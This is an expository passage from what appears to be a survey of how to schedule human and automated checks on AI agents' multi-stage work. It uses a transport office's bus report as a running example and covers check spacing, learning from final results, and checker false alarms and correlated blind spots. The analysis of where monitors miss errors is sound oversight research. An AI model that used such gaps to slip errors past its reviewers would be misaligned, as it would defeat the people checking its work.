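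The paper's nonuniformity principle is that the gaps between checks should never get shorter as the work goes on. An office that followed it might check after sections 1, 4 and 9. The principle depends heavily on one assumption about how reviewers read, and the paper's experiments hardly test that assumption.

### Error plus reading

An oversight schedule S lists the stages s₁ < s₂ < … < s_K at which checks take place. Luo and Ding look for the schedule that minimises

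J(S) = L(S) + c(s₁) + c(s₂) + … + c(s_K)

Here L(S) is the *alignment loss*, the expected squared difference between the released work and what the person wanted, summed over all stages. The cost of a review after stage *s* is c(s), which rises with *s* because the reviewer is assumed to read the whole draft so far.

The loss depends on ρ(r), the expected squared error of the agent's draft *r* stages after the last check. In the earlier random-walk example, ρ(r) = σ²r, which grows without limit.

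In their other example, a stable AR(1) process, the person's requirements drift but keep returning towards an average. Only a share α of the distance from that average carries over to the next stage, which gives

ρ(r) = σ²(1 − α²ʳ)/(1 − α²)

In an AR(1) process with σ² = 1 and α = 0.8, ρ is 1 one stage after a check, 1.64 after two stages, and never more than 2.78. In a random walk, it would reach 10 after ten stages. The AR(1) process might suit a report that follows a familiar template, because the template limits how far wrong the agent can go.

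A check leaves only a share κ of the error, so a gap of *d* stages that ends in a check adds κ[ρ(1) + … + ρ(d)] to the loss. If the agent writes *d* stages after the last check, those stages add ρ(1) + … + ρ(d).

### Why the gaps never shrink

By Proposition 1, if reading costs nothing, the gaps that end in a check differ by at most one stage, because each extra stage in a gap adds more error than the one before. In a random walk with σ² = 1, gaps of five stages and one stage add 15κ + κ = 16κ, while two gaps of three add 6κ + 6κ = 12κ. Moving a stage from a long gap to a short one lowers the error until the gaps are nearly equal.

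Theorem 1 adds the effort of reading, c(s). If c(s) rises with *s*, every optimal schedule has non-decreasing gaps between checks. For example, a schedule with a gap of five stages followed by a gap of three has checks after stages 5 and 8. Swapping the gaps moves the first check to stage 3 and leaves the second at stage 8. The alignment loss stays the same because it depends only on the gap lengths, but the reviewer reads three stages at the first check instead of five, so the original schedule wasn't optimal.

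This argument doesn't use the growth of ρ. It requires only that the error depend on the lengths of the gaps rather than their order, and that a later review cost more than an earlier one. The theorem also allows equal gaps, despite the name of the principle. It doesn't cover the stages after the last check, because nobody reviews them and swapping them with a reviewed gap would change the loss.

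Theorem 2 shows that if the penalty for reading each extra stage is high enough, exceeding ρ(T − K) − κρ(2), where T is the number of stages, all K checks belong right after the first K stages, one per stage. Moving the last check one stage later would remove at most ρ(T − K) of error, the amount in the stage furthest from any check, but it would add at least κρ(2) in remaining error and one more stage of reading.

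With ten stages, three checks, σ² = 1 and κ = 0.2, the threshold is 7 − 0.4 = 6.6 per stage read. At that value, checks after stages 1, 2 and 3 give a total of 68.2, compared with 55 for no review and 49 for one check after stage 3. An office in that position should therefore check once. The theorem gives three early checks only because the model fixes their number at three.

### A worked example

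A more realistic reading cost might be 0.4 per stage. Luo and Ding show that checks after stages 1, 4 and 9 are optimal at this cost, again with ten stages, a random walk, σ² = 1 and κ = 0.2.

| Checks after stages | Alignment loss | Reading cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 0 | 55.0 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 |
| 8 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 13.4 |
| 4 and 9 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 11.2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 28.6 | 2.4 | 31.0 |
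| 1, 3 and 6 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 1, 4 and 9 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| 3, 6 and 9 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 11.8 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 16.6 |

With checks after stages 1, 4 and 9, the three reviewed gaps contain one, three and five stages. They add 0.2 × (1 + 6 + 15) = 4.4 to the loss, and the unreviewed tenth stage adds 1. The reviewer reads 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 stages, at a cost of 5.6.

The first check achieves most of the improvement. A single review of the finished work lowers the total from 55 to 15, and moving that review to stage 8 lowers it to 13.4. A second check lowers it to 11.2. A third saves only 0.2 more, and with four checks even the best schedule raises the total to 11.4. The model doesn't count the interruption itself, so an office that added even a small fixed amount per review would stop at two.

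Luo and Ding give a greedy algorithm for finding the best schedule when requirements follow a random walk and reading cost is proportional to draft length. It starts with one stage before each check and none after the last, then adds the remaining stages one at a time wherever the next one costs least. With three checks, the reviewer reads each stage before the first check three times, each stage between the first and second checks twice, and each stage between the second and third checks once.

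At the start of the example, one more stage would add 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6 to the total being minimized if placed in the first gap, 1.2 in the second, 0.8 in the third and 1.0 after the last check, so the algorithm puts it in the third gap. Each stage added to a gap raises the amount the next one there would add, so choosing the smallest increase every time never rules out a better schedule later. After seven such steps, the gaps contain one, three and five stages, and one stage follows the last check.

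To use the algorithm, the office must supply κ and the ratio of the reading cost to σ². Luo and Ding suggest setting κ according to how effective the reviewer feels their feedback is, which is a weak basis for choosing between schedules whose totals differ by less than 1.

Putting the last check on the finished work is also appealing. In the example, this raises the best total for three checks from 11.0 to 11.6, because the reviewer has to read all ten sections to improve the last one. If reading added nothing to the total, the last check would fall on the finished work anyway, for instance with checks after stages 3, 6 and 10. The extra 0.6 seems acceptable, since the final review can also find contradictions between sections, a benefit the model leaves out.

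### When one final review is enough

The advantage of several checks also depends on how ρ grows. If the requirements follow the AR(1) process with α = 0.8 and the rest of the example is unchanged, the total is 22.9 without review and 8.58 with one review of the finished work. The best schedules with two and three checks give higher totals than the single final review, at 8.63 and 9.08 respectively.

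A single final review is therefore slightly better than any schedule with two or three checks. An early check improves later drafts only by reducing the uncertainty behind them, and here that uncertainty soon returns to nearly its previous level. The reviewer also still has to reread the early stages at the end.

The shape of ρ therefore matters at least as much as where the checks are placed, but neither of Luo and Ding's experiments measures it. The comparison also leaves out inherited errors and rewriting, both of which favour an early check.

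### Reviewers who read only what is new

A reviewer who reads only the sections written since the previous check reads each section once, so the total reading effort is λs_K, where λ is the effort per stage and s_K is the stage of the final check. The positions of the earlier checks don't affect this total. For any given final check, only the alignment loss remains to be minimised, and by the reasoning behind Proposition 1, it is smallest when the gaps are as equal as possible.

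| Checks after stages | Total if the reviewer rereads everything | Total if the reviewer reads only new sections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 1, 4 and 9 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| 3, 6 and 9 | 11.8 | 8.2 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 16.6 | 10.6 |

The best three-check schedule is now the plan from the first bus example, with checks after sections 3, 6 and 9. Even spacing remains optimal in this example if the reviewer reads the new sections and rereads up to a quarter of the older text. With more rereading than that, the best schedule has an earlier first check.

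Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, reach a similar result from a different starting point. In their model, a check covers only the work since the last one and costs the same however long that stretch is. If the check finds an error, the agent repeats the stretch. The best interval is then constant, at roughly the square root of the ratio of a check's cost to the error rate per step. If a check costs as much as one step and the error rate is 1%, the best interval is about ten steps. In tests with GPT-6 Astra, Zhao and colleagues correctly predicted the best interval at every checking cost they tried, although a program rather than a person did the checking.

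Under Luo and Ding's own assumptions, a stage keeps the share κ of its error after its first review, and later reviews don't reduce it further. Rereading section 1 at every checkpoint therefore takes time without reducing the error, so a sensible reviewer in the model would read only the new sections and space the checks evenly.

In practice, people reread because it helps them see, for example, whether section 6 contradicts section 2. Suppose each review instead removed 80% of the remaining error in all the stages it covered. The best three checks in the example would then come after stages 1, 6 and 9, with a gap of five stages followed by one of three. The principle fails here because the order of the gaps now affects the error.

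Growing gaps between checks are therefore the right choice when the reviewer has to reread most of the draft and gains little from doing so. This may be true of a long argument or an unfamiliar program, where the reviewer needs the earlier text just to understand the new part. It is less true of the bus report, where a reviewer can check the cost of repairs in section 7 without rereading the background in section 1.

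The model also leaves out where a particular mistake happens. A reviewer who checked the bus report after section 1 would have seen only a correct background section. They would not have found the misreading of "cost" until after section 4, when three sections would need rewriting instead of two. The early check would help only if the reviewer thought to mention lifetime costs before the misreading happened.

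### Two experiments

Luo and Ding tested five schedules with three checks each, and a version with no review. The first study used the related-work task described earlier, with 40 papers accepted at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The reviewer had the published section and told the agent what to revise and what to cover next. A judge then scored coverage and factual accuracy from 1 to 10.

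In the second study, the agent built ten web pages, each in ten steps that each added a major section. The reviewer compared a screenshot of the page so far with a design document that the agent couldn't see. The judge scored how well the finished page matched the design and how clear its layout was.

| Checks after stages | Related work: tokens read | Related work: quality (standard error) | Web pages: stages read | Web pages: quality (standard error) |
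|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.93 (0.16) | 0 | 4.36 (0.28) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 511 | 4.86 (0.18) | 6 | 6.21 (0.30) |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 819 | 4.94 (0.12) | 10 | 7.74 (0.21) |
| 1, 4 and 9 | 1,122 | 5.06 (0.18) | 14 | 7.04 (0.23) |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 1,180 | 5.01 (0.13) | 15 | 7.56 (0.20) |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 1,797 | 5.05 (0.12) | 24 | 6.58 (0.26) |

In both studies, every review schedule did better than no review. In the related-work study, the positions of the checks made little visible difference. The best and worst review schedules were 0.20 points apart, about one standard error. Checks after the first three paragraphs achieved 82% of the largest gain with less than half the reading. The reviewer already had the complete target text, so it may have given the agent most of the useful guidance at the first check.

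Timing mattered more for the web pages. Pages scored 1.16 points higher with checks after stages 1, 3 and 6 than with checks after stages 7, 8 and 9, a difference well beyond the standard errors even with only ten pages. On one page, for World Health Day 2026, the early schedule produced the required news section but the late one didn't. These results suggest that the share of error left after a review grows as more work accumulates, whereas the model keeps κ constant.

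These results support early feedback more than they support growing gaps. Four of the five schedules satisfy Theorem 1, including the nearly even one. The exception has no check until stage 7, so its poor result on the web pages may come from the late start rather than the shrinking gaps after it. A schedule such as 4, 7 and 9 would have tested shrinking gaps more fairly. The nearly even schedule scored higher on the web pages than checks after stages 1, 4 and 9, and was within one standard error of the best.

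Luo and Ding score each schedule on quality and amount of reading combined, then identify the schedules that score best under some weighting of the two. Each study has two such schedules, and all of them have non-decreasing gaps. But checking after stages 1, 2 and 3 requires the least reading by design, so that schedule must score best when reading is weighted heavily enough. Only the other winner in each study was in question, and three of the four remaining candidates had non-decreasing gaps, as the theorem requires.

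They also show that their algorithm would choose the winning schedules for certain values of κ and the reading cost. κ has to be between about 0.11 and 0.31 for checks after 1, 4 and 9, and at least 0.67 for checks after 1, 3 and 6. Nobody measured κ in either study, so this shows only that the model can be made to fit the results. However, the random-walk model with κ = 0.8 does put the five web-page schedules in the observed order of quality, except that the top two are reversed.

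The first study used DeepSeek's language models as agent, reviewer and judge, and the second used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both reviewer and judge. A judge may give higher ratings to work that followed advice from the same model. Simulated reviewers also don't get tired, lose track of the work between checks or skim text they have already read, which is why the timing of checks would matter for a human reviewer.

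Neither study included a single final review, so neither can show whether three checks along the way are better than one at the end. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested a check only at the end of a chain of agents and found it barely better than no check. But the check was automated and could only detect errors, not correct them, so a poor result was almost certain.

### Early feedback about the goal

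In Luo and Ding's model, the second section is no more important than the eighth. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues tested this more directly in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) by removing a piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplying it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

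| Missing information and benchmark | Never supplied | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | Full instructions from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas (short tasks using software tools) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro (code repairs) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

On the short tool-using tasks, clarifying the goal after 10% of the work helped nearly as much as clarifying it at the start. By 30%, about three-quarters of the benefit was gone, and the success rate was 0.50. Clarifying missing inputs, such as which data source to use, helped less, but its benefit declined more gradually. In the code repairs, a late clarification of the goal still gave more than half the benefit of an early one. A third benchmark showed no clear effect, partly because agents rarely succeeded even with full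 instructions.

The samples are small, with 18 to 28 combinations of task and model in each row, but the results are still a better reason for an early first check than the work of rereading is. The transport office should confirm the meaning of "cost" as soon as the agent has written down its question, but it can wait a little longer to settle which table of electricity prices to use. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) accordingly proposes that the user and the agent agree on milestones for checks before the work starts, such as a finished outline, and add a check whenever the agent meets an ambiguity.

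### Schedules that respond to the work

Luo and Ding schedule all the checks before the agent starts, so the next check is the same whether section 1 is terrible or perfect. They suggest that future work let the number of checks adapt, and other researchers have since tried adaptive schedules.

*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had one language model supervise another while it fixed bugs. The supervisor first checks the work after five steps. If the work is on track or has only minor faults, the supervisor gives advice and lengthens the interval before the next check by two steps, up to 20 steps. If the bug-fixing model is stuck or about to make things worse, the supervisor discards the proposed step, makes the model try again and returns to a five-step interval. In a run without serious trouble, the first four checks come after steps 5, 12, 21 and 32.

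The gaps between checks also grow under the adaptive schedule, but because the agent keeps doing well rather than because the draft takes longer to read. They shrink again after a serious error, which never happens under Theorem 1. Wang, Ye and colleagues compared the adaptive schedule with fixed intervals on 300 bug-fixing tasks, using the same kinds of correction throughout.

| Time between checks | Tasks solved | Checks per task |
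|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, starting at 5 steps | 42.3% | 5.9 |
| Every 3 steps | 45.7% | 12.5 |
| Every 5 steps | 42.0% | 8.0 |
| Every 7 steps | 33.3% | 5.1 |

The adaptive schedule matched a check every five steps in tasks solved, with about a quarter fewer checks. Checking every three steps required twice as many checks and led to slightly more tasks solved, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When the adaptive schedule lengthened the interval by six steps after each good check instead of two, the share of tasks solved fell to 34.0%.

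The agent in this comparison ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old model that solved only 17% of the tasks without supervision. The complete system raised that by 25.3 percentage points, but it added only 4.7 points with GPT-5-mini, which solved 48.3% unsupervised. Any schedule of checks has less room to improve the results of a stronger agent. For a human reviewer, a good section is also only limited evidence that the next one will be good, as the sudden losses in DELEGATE-52 showed.

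A further problem arises when several agents share one reviewer, who can't help them all at once. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search for missing information, ask a shared person or continue with other parts of their tasks. They prove that no rule that ranks each task separately always gives the best order for answering questions, because each answer delays the others. An agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking early, because it can keep working while it waits. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimated how the tasks in each pair would delay each other cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three simpler rules.

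The person's attention can also run out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that sending more actions for approval can make the outcome less safe, because routine requests use up the attention that a dangerous one needs. In Luo and Ding's model, κ would then rise with the number of checks, so the third review of the bus report might remove less error than the first. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) recommends that reviewers spend their time where it improves quality most, instead of spreading it evenly. In the bus report, they would read the question in section 2 and the cost calculations in section 7 closely, and skim the background in section 1.

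## What a final result reveals about early mistakes

The schedules in the previous section help a reviewer finish one report. An office that uses its agent often may also want to know which stage keeps going wrong, based on which finished reports it accepted and which it rejected. Researchers call this problem *credit assignment*, and developers face it too when they train a model. In *outcome supervision* they label only the final result, while in *process supervision* they label individual steps, which takes more work because someone has to judge each one.

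### Why the signal fades

Suppose the transport office tries two versions of its brief. With the first, the agent always gets section 2 right, and with the second, it always makes a mistake there. Nobody reads section 2, and the office records only whether each finished report is right. If the agent introduces and corrects mistakes at the rates used earlier (0.1 and 0.2 per section), the recorded results for the two briefs will be very similar.

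| | Final reports right if section 2 is right | Final reports right if section 2 is wrong | Reports needed per version to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 43% | 0% | About 10 |
| Repair at 0.2 per section | 69% | 63% | About 1,060 |

The last column is based on a common standard, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. At five reports a month, the office would need about 35 years to collect enough reports from an agent that repairs its mistakes. Repair makes the finished work more reliable, but it also makes it harder to tell from the result where mistakes happen. A mistake in section 9 would be much easier to detect, because 90% of reports would be right without it and 20% with it.

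### The critical horizon

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, derives a general limit from this loss of information. In the model, work passes through H stages and then a final test, which it passes or fails. Someone who sees only the test results wants to tell whether stage t works properly or has a fault. The difference that the fault makes to the results is at most

η^(H−t) · Δ²

and the furthest distance from the end at which *n* results could reveal the fault is roughly

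H_crit ≈ ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H − t | Number of stages between stage t and the final result |
| Δ² | How much the fault changes the condition of the work immediately after stage t, measured by a statistic called chi-squared divergence (0 means no change) |
| η (eta) | Largest share of that difference that can survive one further stage, from 0 (none) to 1 (all) |
| n | Number of independent runs with a known result |
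| H_crit | The critical horizon, in stages before the end |

Emadi's main example is a factory that makes computer chips in 50 stages and tests 10,000 finished wafers, with Δ² = 0.2. The numerator is ln(2,000), or about 7.6. If η is 0.85, the horizon is about 47 stages, so the final tests can't reliably reveal a fault at the very beginning. If η is 0.90, the horizon is about 72 stages, longer than the whole process. Testing twice as many wafers would extend the 47-stage horizon by only about four stages.

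These figures are upper limits, so a fault within the horizon may still go undetected. When η is 0.90, the formula leaves open whether final tests are enough, though Emadi concludes that they are. In one of Emadi's simulations, a simple test did no better than chance at detecting faults about 23 or more stages before the end, although the formula put the limit at 26.

More data can still reveal a fault beyond the horizon, but the amount needed grows exponentially with distance. Emadi prices a final test at $10 per wafer and a measurement partway through at $50. The full formula gives a minimum of 13,700 final tests, costing $137,000, to cover all 50 stages when η is 0.85 and the probabilities of the two kinds of wrong conclusion are allowed to add up to 0.1. Adding a measurement after stage 25 lowers the minimum to about 240 wafers and the total cost to about $14,000.

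Rerunning an agent from the same point also adds less information than one might expect, because the new runs tend to repeat the same mistakes. When Emadi had a language model continue its solutions to school mathematics problems, 16 continuations gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

The size of η for real agents is unclear. The simulations that confirm the rate of decay use artificial processes built to satisfy the model's assumptions, and Emadi did not measure η for an agent doing long tasks. Emadi does cite a 2024 study by Kazemnejad and colleagues, in which models trained on final results gave nearly the same score to all early steps. The theory predicts this, although other weaknesses in training could also cause it.

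### Spacing checks to locate faults

A check partway through gives a new result, so a fault only has to remain detectable until the next check. The hardest fault to locate is then one at the start of the longest stretch without a check. If every stage obscures earlier faults equally, evenly spaced checks protect best against this worst case. With *m* checks before the final result, the longest stretch can be as short as H/(m + 1), rounded up.

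For a ten-section report with three checks and a known final result, Emadi's rule places the checks after sections 2, 5 and 7, so no gap is longer than three sections. The best schedule in the earlier example from Luo and Ding's model, with checks after sections 1, 4 and 9, leaves a gap of five sections. With η = 0.85, locating a fault at the start of that five-section gap would take about 38% more reports.

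The two recommendations differ because the checks have different purposes. Luo and Ding want to improve one report, and the gaps between their checks never shrink because a longer draft takes more effort to reread. In Emadi's model, a check records the condition of the work without correcting it, and takes the same effort at any stage. Emadi's aim is to learn about every stage from many runs, including stages near the end that would need little rewriting. An office that wants to finish this month's bus report has a good reason to check section 2 early, even if it learns nothing about section 8 from that check.

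Emadi compared schedules in a simulated 20-step process with three checks.

| Checks after steps | Longest gap | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 10 and 15 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 2, 13 and 14 (random) | 11 | 0.69 |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 14 | 0.77 |
| 14, 16 and 18 | 14 | 0.77 |

The early schedule does badly because it leaves the last 14 steps without a check. A less extreme schedule, such as checks after steps 3, 8 and 14, would leave gaps of at most six steps and should do nearly as well as even spacing.

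If some stages blur the signal more than others, the checks should be spaced unevenly. Emadi measures the loss at each stage as ln(1/η) and adds up the losses from one stage to the next. The rule places a check at the last stage before the total exceeds the limit set by the available data, then starts counting again. In an example with 50 contacts between a company and its customers, η is 0.6 for the first 11 contacts and 0.95 for the rest. With 1,000 customers and Δ² = 0.3, one check after contact 16 meets the formula's condition, but a check at the midpoint would come too late.

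This rule minimises the number of checks, so it places each one as late as possible. If the company has already decided to make one check, placing it after contact 7 could work better. By Emadi's formula, the minimum number of customers would fall from about 960 to about 150. An early check is better here because the early contacts obscure the most information, but a late check would be better if the last contacts were the noisy ones.

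### Training on results or on steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was an early comparison of outcome and process supervision for language models. One concern was that a model can reach the right answer through invalid steps, and outcome supervision would reward those steps because it labels only the answer.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people check each step of model-written solutions. They then trained a second model, called a verifier, to predict those judgements and used it to assess candidate solutions. The earlier method trained the verifier only on whether the final answer was right. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain from labelling steps at about 8%. The step labels, known as PRM800K, became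 a standard source of training data.

Because human labels are expensive, later methods often have a model continue from each step many times and count the step as good if some continuation reaches the right answer. But a model can make a mistake and then recover, so these methods can label a wrong step as correct.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, question whether step labels are necessary at all. They assume that each step earns a hidden reward and that the final score is the sum of these rewards. A developer can look for step rewards whose sums match the recorded scores, then train on those estimates as if someone had labelled every step. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic term, the error in estimating how well a new way of acting would score is at most

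H^(3/2) · √(C/N)

where H is the number of steps and N the number of recorded runs. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new way of acting takes a particular action in a particular situation and how often the recorded runs did. If C stays constant, doubling the number of steps raises the amount of data that guarantees a given accuracy by a factor of eight. That is a large increase, but far smaller than exponential growth over a long process. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

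The result depends on the final score being a sum, because a better section 2 then always raises the total. Suppose instead that the office accepts a bus report only if all ten sections are right, and that each section other than section 2 is independently right with probability 0.9. Section 2 can then affect the verdict in only 39% of reports, because the other 61% have an error elsewhere and would be rejected anyway.

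It also requires different runs to pass through the same situations, so that a developer can separate what happened before a situation from what happened after. If a situation is all the text written so far, two long reports will almost never share the same one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this case the last situation contains the entire run, so the recorded data must cover whole runs, and C can become exponentially larger. For the same reason, Emadi considers their result inapplicable to long processes in which every step can fail. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also identifies a "fundamental separation" between the two kinds of feedback, using a problem that existing methods solve efficiently with feedback at every step.

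These papers therefore don't contradict each other. Final scores can replace step labels when each score adds up the quality of the parts and many runs share the same intermediate situations. An accept-or-reject verdict on a long report meets neither condition.

### Finding the first wrong step

Recent methods for locating mistakes differ mainly in whether they judge a step's quality from results or from the step itself. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model on final results to estimate the chance that an unfinished solution will succeed, then treats a large drop in that estimate as the sign of the first wrong step.

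*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) also uses only results, but its model writes out its reasoning and marks each step as right or wrong before predicting whether the whole solution is correct. The model is trained with reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to produce the kinds of output that earned a reward. It earns a reward only if its prediction about the whole solution is right, so nobody has to label the steps.

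The models were tested on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none.

| Model | Labels in the added training | ProcessBench score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with AutoPSV, 3,200 solutions | Results | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with AutoPSV, 197,000 solutions | Results | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRM800K | Human step labels | 56.5 |
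| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with Fan and colleagues' method, 3,200 solutions | Results | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with Fan and colleagues' method, 3,200 solutions | Results | 85.2 |

The AutoPSV scores are roughly what one would expect if final results reveal little about individual steps. Even with about 60 times as much data, the method did worse than the same model did by reading the solutions. The model trained on human labels is older and differs in other ways, so its score doesn't show that such labels are useless.

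Emadi's limit applies to tests based on results alone, so the success of Fan and colleagues doesn't refute it. Their model could already judge many steps, and the rewards encouraged it to check them more carefully. When they removed the written reasoning, training improved the score by only 0.7 points instead of 13.9. The method can fail if a model learns to predict the result without judging the steps well. Qwen2.5-7B got better at predicting results, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined.

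On agent tasks, the gains were much smaller. Three models found the first error in 41.5% to 43.7% of cases before training and improved by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. On one set of questions, the largest model got worse. Fan and colleagues explain that an agent can fail because it left out an action, gathered too little evidence or explored without making progress, even though no single step is clearly invalid. For example, a bus report without a section on repairs can fail even if every sentence in it is correct. This explanation matches their theory, in which learning to predict results is guaranteed to teach a model about steps only to the extent that the steps' correctness determines the result.

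A reader who judges each step in order can also blame the wrong one, because inherited errors often become visible well after the step that caused them. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that checks whether the earlier text supports each step and whether the next step can properly build on it. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the method splits the passage into smaller steps and checks again. It then compares the possible sources of the problem, including earlier steps, instead of blaming the place where the problem first appeared.

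In *CausalOPD*, Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026) instead compare each step with written rules about the subject. They trained small models for medical diagnosis, legal judgments and industrial faults. A larger model marks each step as verified, violated or unresolved. Training then starts from the first violated step and keeps the verified steps before it. If an earlier step is unresolved, the main method leaves that solution out, so missing evidence doesn't count as proof that a step is right. The rate of right conclusions with wrong reasoning was 4.4%, compared with 15.7% under another method.

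### Reviewing a single report

With one report and Δ² = 0.2, Emadi's critical horizon is zero, so a single verdict of "rejected" can't reliably identify a fault even in the last section, let alone the misreading in section 2. But the reviewer has the whole text and can judge section 2 directly, so this limit on learning from results doesn't count against a final review in which someone reads the report and its sources. Because the agent can learn little from a bare rejection, the reviewer should name the section where the mistake began.

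The case for spacing checks evenly doesn't apply to a single report either. Even spacing is useful when a fault could be anywhere and the only evidence is a series of results. An office reviewing one report usually has better information, such as which sections later ones depend on, and it also has to consider how much work a late correction would undo.

The methods for finding the first wrong step are more useful here. A reviewer who doubts the recommendation in section 10 can trace it back through the sections it depends on until the mistake no longer appears. The agent can then keep the sections before the mistake and redo only the later ones that depend on it. As in Zhang and colleagues' method, an unchecked section should count as unresolved rather than correct.

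Checking every step isn't enough if the checks are too narrow. Emadi used an automated check on 50 of a model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Eight solutions had wrong answers even though at least 80% of their steps passed, and in six of those eight, every step passed. The check tested only whether the calculations were numerically consistent, so it couldn't detect when the model had set up a problem incorrectly.

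An office that produces many reports can avoid much of the credit-assignment problem by having reviewers record the section where each mistake began. With 60 reports a year, these records give direct evidence of where mistakes most often begin. They will still miss mistakes that nobody noticed and undercount those in sections that reviewers only skim.

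## Automated checks between stages

A person who can check the bus report only three times must choose carefully where to do it, but software can check every section, or every step within a section. The check can be a test that recalculates the agent's figures, a second model that reviews the work, or a vote among several attempts at the same step. All of these methods also make mistakes, and checking more often produces more mistakes.

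*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) points out that false claims are easy to detect when they violate arithmetic, a formal specification or a cited source, but detecting others takes much the same expertise as producing the right answer. A program that redoes the sums in the bus report won't catch the misreading of "cost", and a second model that reads the same brief may make the same mistake.

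Tests also need working tools. In the model from *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a check that runs the work costs less than a reviewer and catches at least as many errors, until its tools degrade unnoticed. For example, if a price database started returning last year's electricity prices, a program that looked up the prices again would confirm the outdated figures.

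### The break-even condition

Suppose the agent gets a share ε of its steps wrong and the checker detects a share *d* of those errors. The checker also raises a false alarm on a share *f* of the correct steps, and with probability *g* the agent responds to a false alarm by damaging a step that was right. If the agent repairs every detected error, the probability that a step is right after the check is

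(1 − ε)(1 − fg) + εd

The first term covers correct steps that survive the check, and the second covers errors that the agent repairs. Without a check, the probability is 1 − ε, so checking helps only if

εd > (1 − ε)fg

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives the same condition with one more factor, the share of detected errors that the agent repairs.

In a task of 100 steps where ε is 1%, *d* is 90% and *f* is 2%, the product formula gives the agent about a 37% chance of finishing without an error if nobody checks its work. With a check after every step, the checker catches an average of 0.9 errors per task and raises about two false alarms. More than two-thirds of its alarms are therefore false, even though it passes 98% of correct steps. The table shows how much the results depend on the agent's response to alarms.

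| Errors per step | Success without checks | False alarms harmless | 10% do damage | 25% do damage | 50% do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 61% | 50% | 38% | 23% |
| 1% | 37% | 90% | 74% | 55% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 81% | 60% | 36% |

At an error rate of 1%, checking stops helping once about 45% of false alarms do damage. At 0.1%, that threshold falls to about 4.5%, because the checker has fewer errors to find but about as many correct steps to flag by mistake. The same checker can therefore help a weak agent and harm a strong one. If a quarter of false alarms do damage, it raises the weaker agent's success rate from 37% to 55% and lowers the stronger one's from 90% to 60%. An office that switches to a better agent should retest whether its checker still helps.

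Incomplete repair makes the condition harder to meet. If the agent repairs only 80% of the detected errors, the break-even point at a 1% error rate drops from 45% to 36%. The small model in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test repaired roughly that share when given a full explanation. The value of *g* probably depends on the kind of check. An agent can check a second model's comment against the source and reject it, but if a faulty test fails on correct code, the agent may have to break the code to pass.

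### Repeating a check

Running an unreliable check several times on the same answer and taking the majority verdict can be much more reliable than running it once. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the chance of a wrong majority verdict after *N* independent checks is at most e^(−N/18), which is below 0.4% for 101 checks.

Automated checks are hard to make independent of each other. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models checks that share blind spots, so that some wrong answers pass almost every time. Suppose a checker misses 10% of errors. If its misses were independent, three checks in a row would let through only 0.1%. But if half of those misses are errors it can never detect, about 5% will get through all three checks. Asking the same model again is easy but can't bring the rate below 5%. A different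 kind of check, such as comparing a figure with its source, might catch some of the remaining errors.

In the *Verification Allocation* model, even perfect checks between stages leave some errors, because the agent can make a new mistake after the last check.

### A puzzle with a million steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to correct a much longer chain of steps in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. An agent with a 1% error rate per move would typically fail after about 100 moves.

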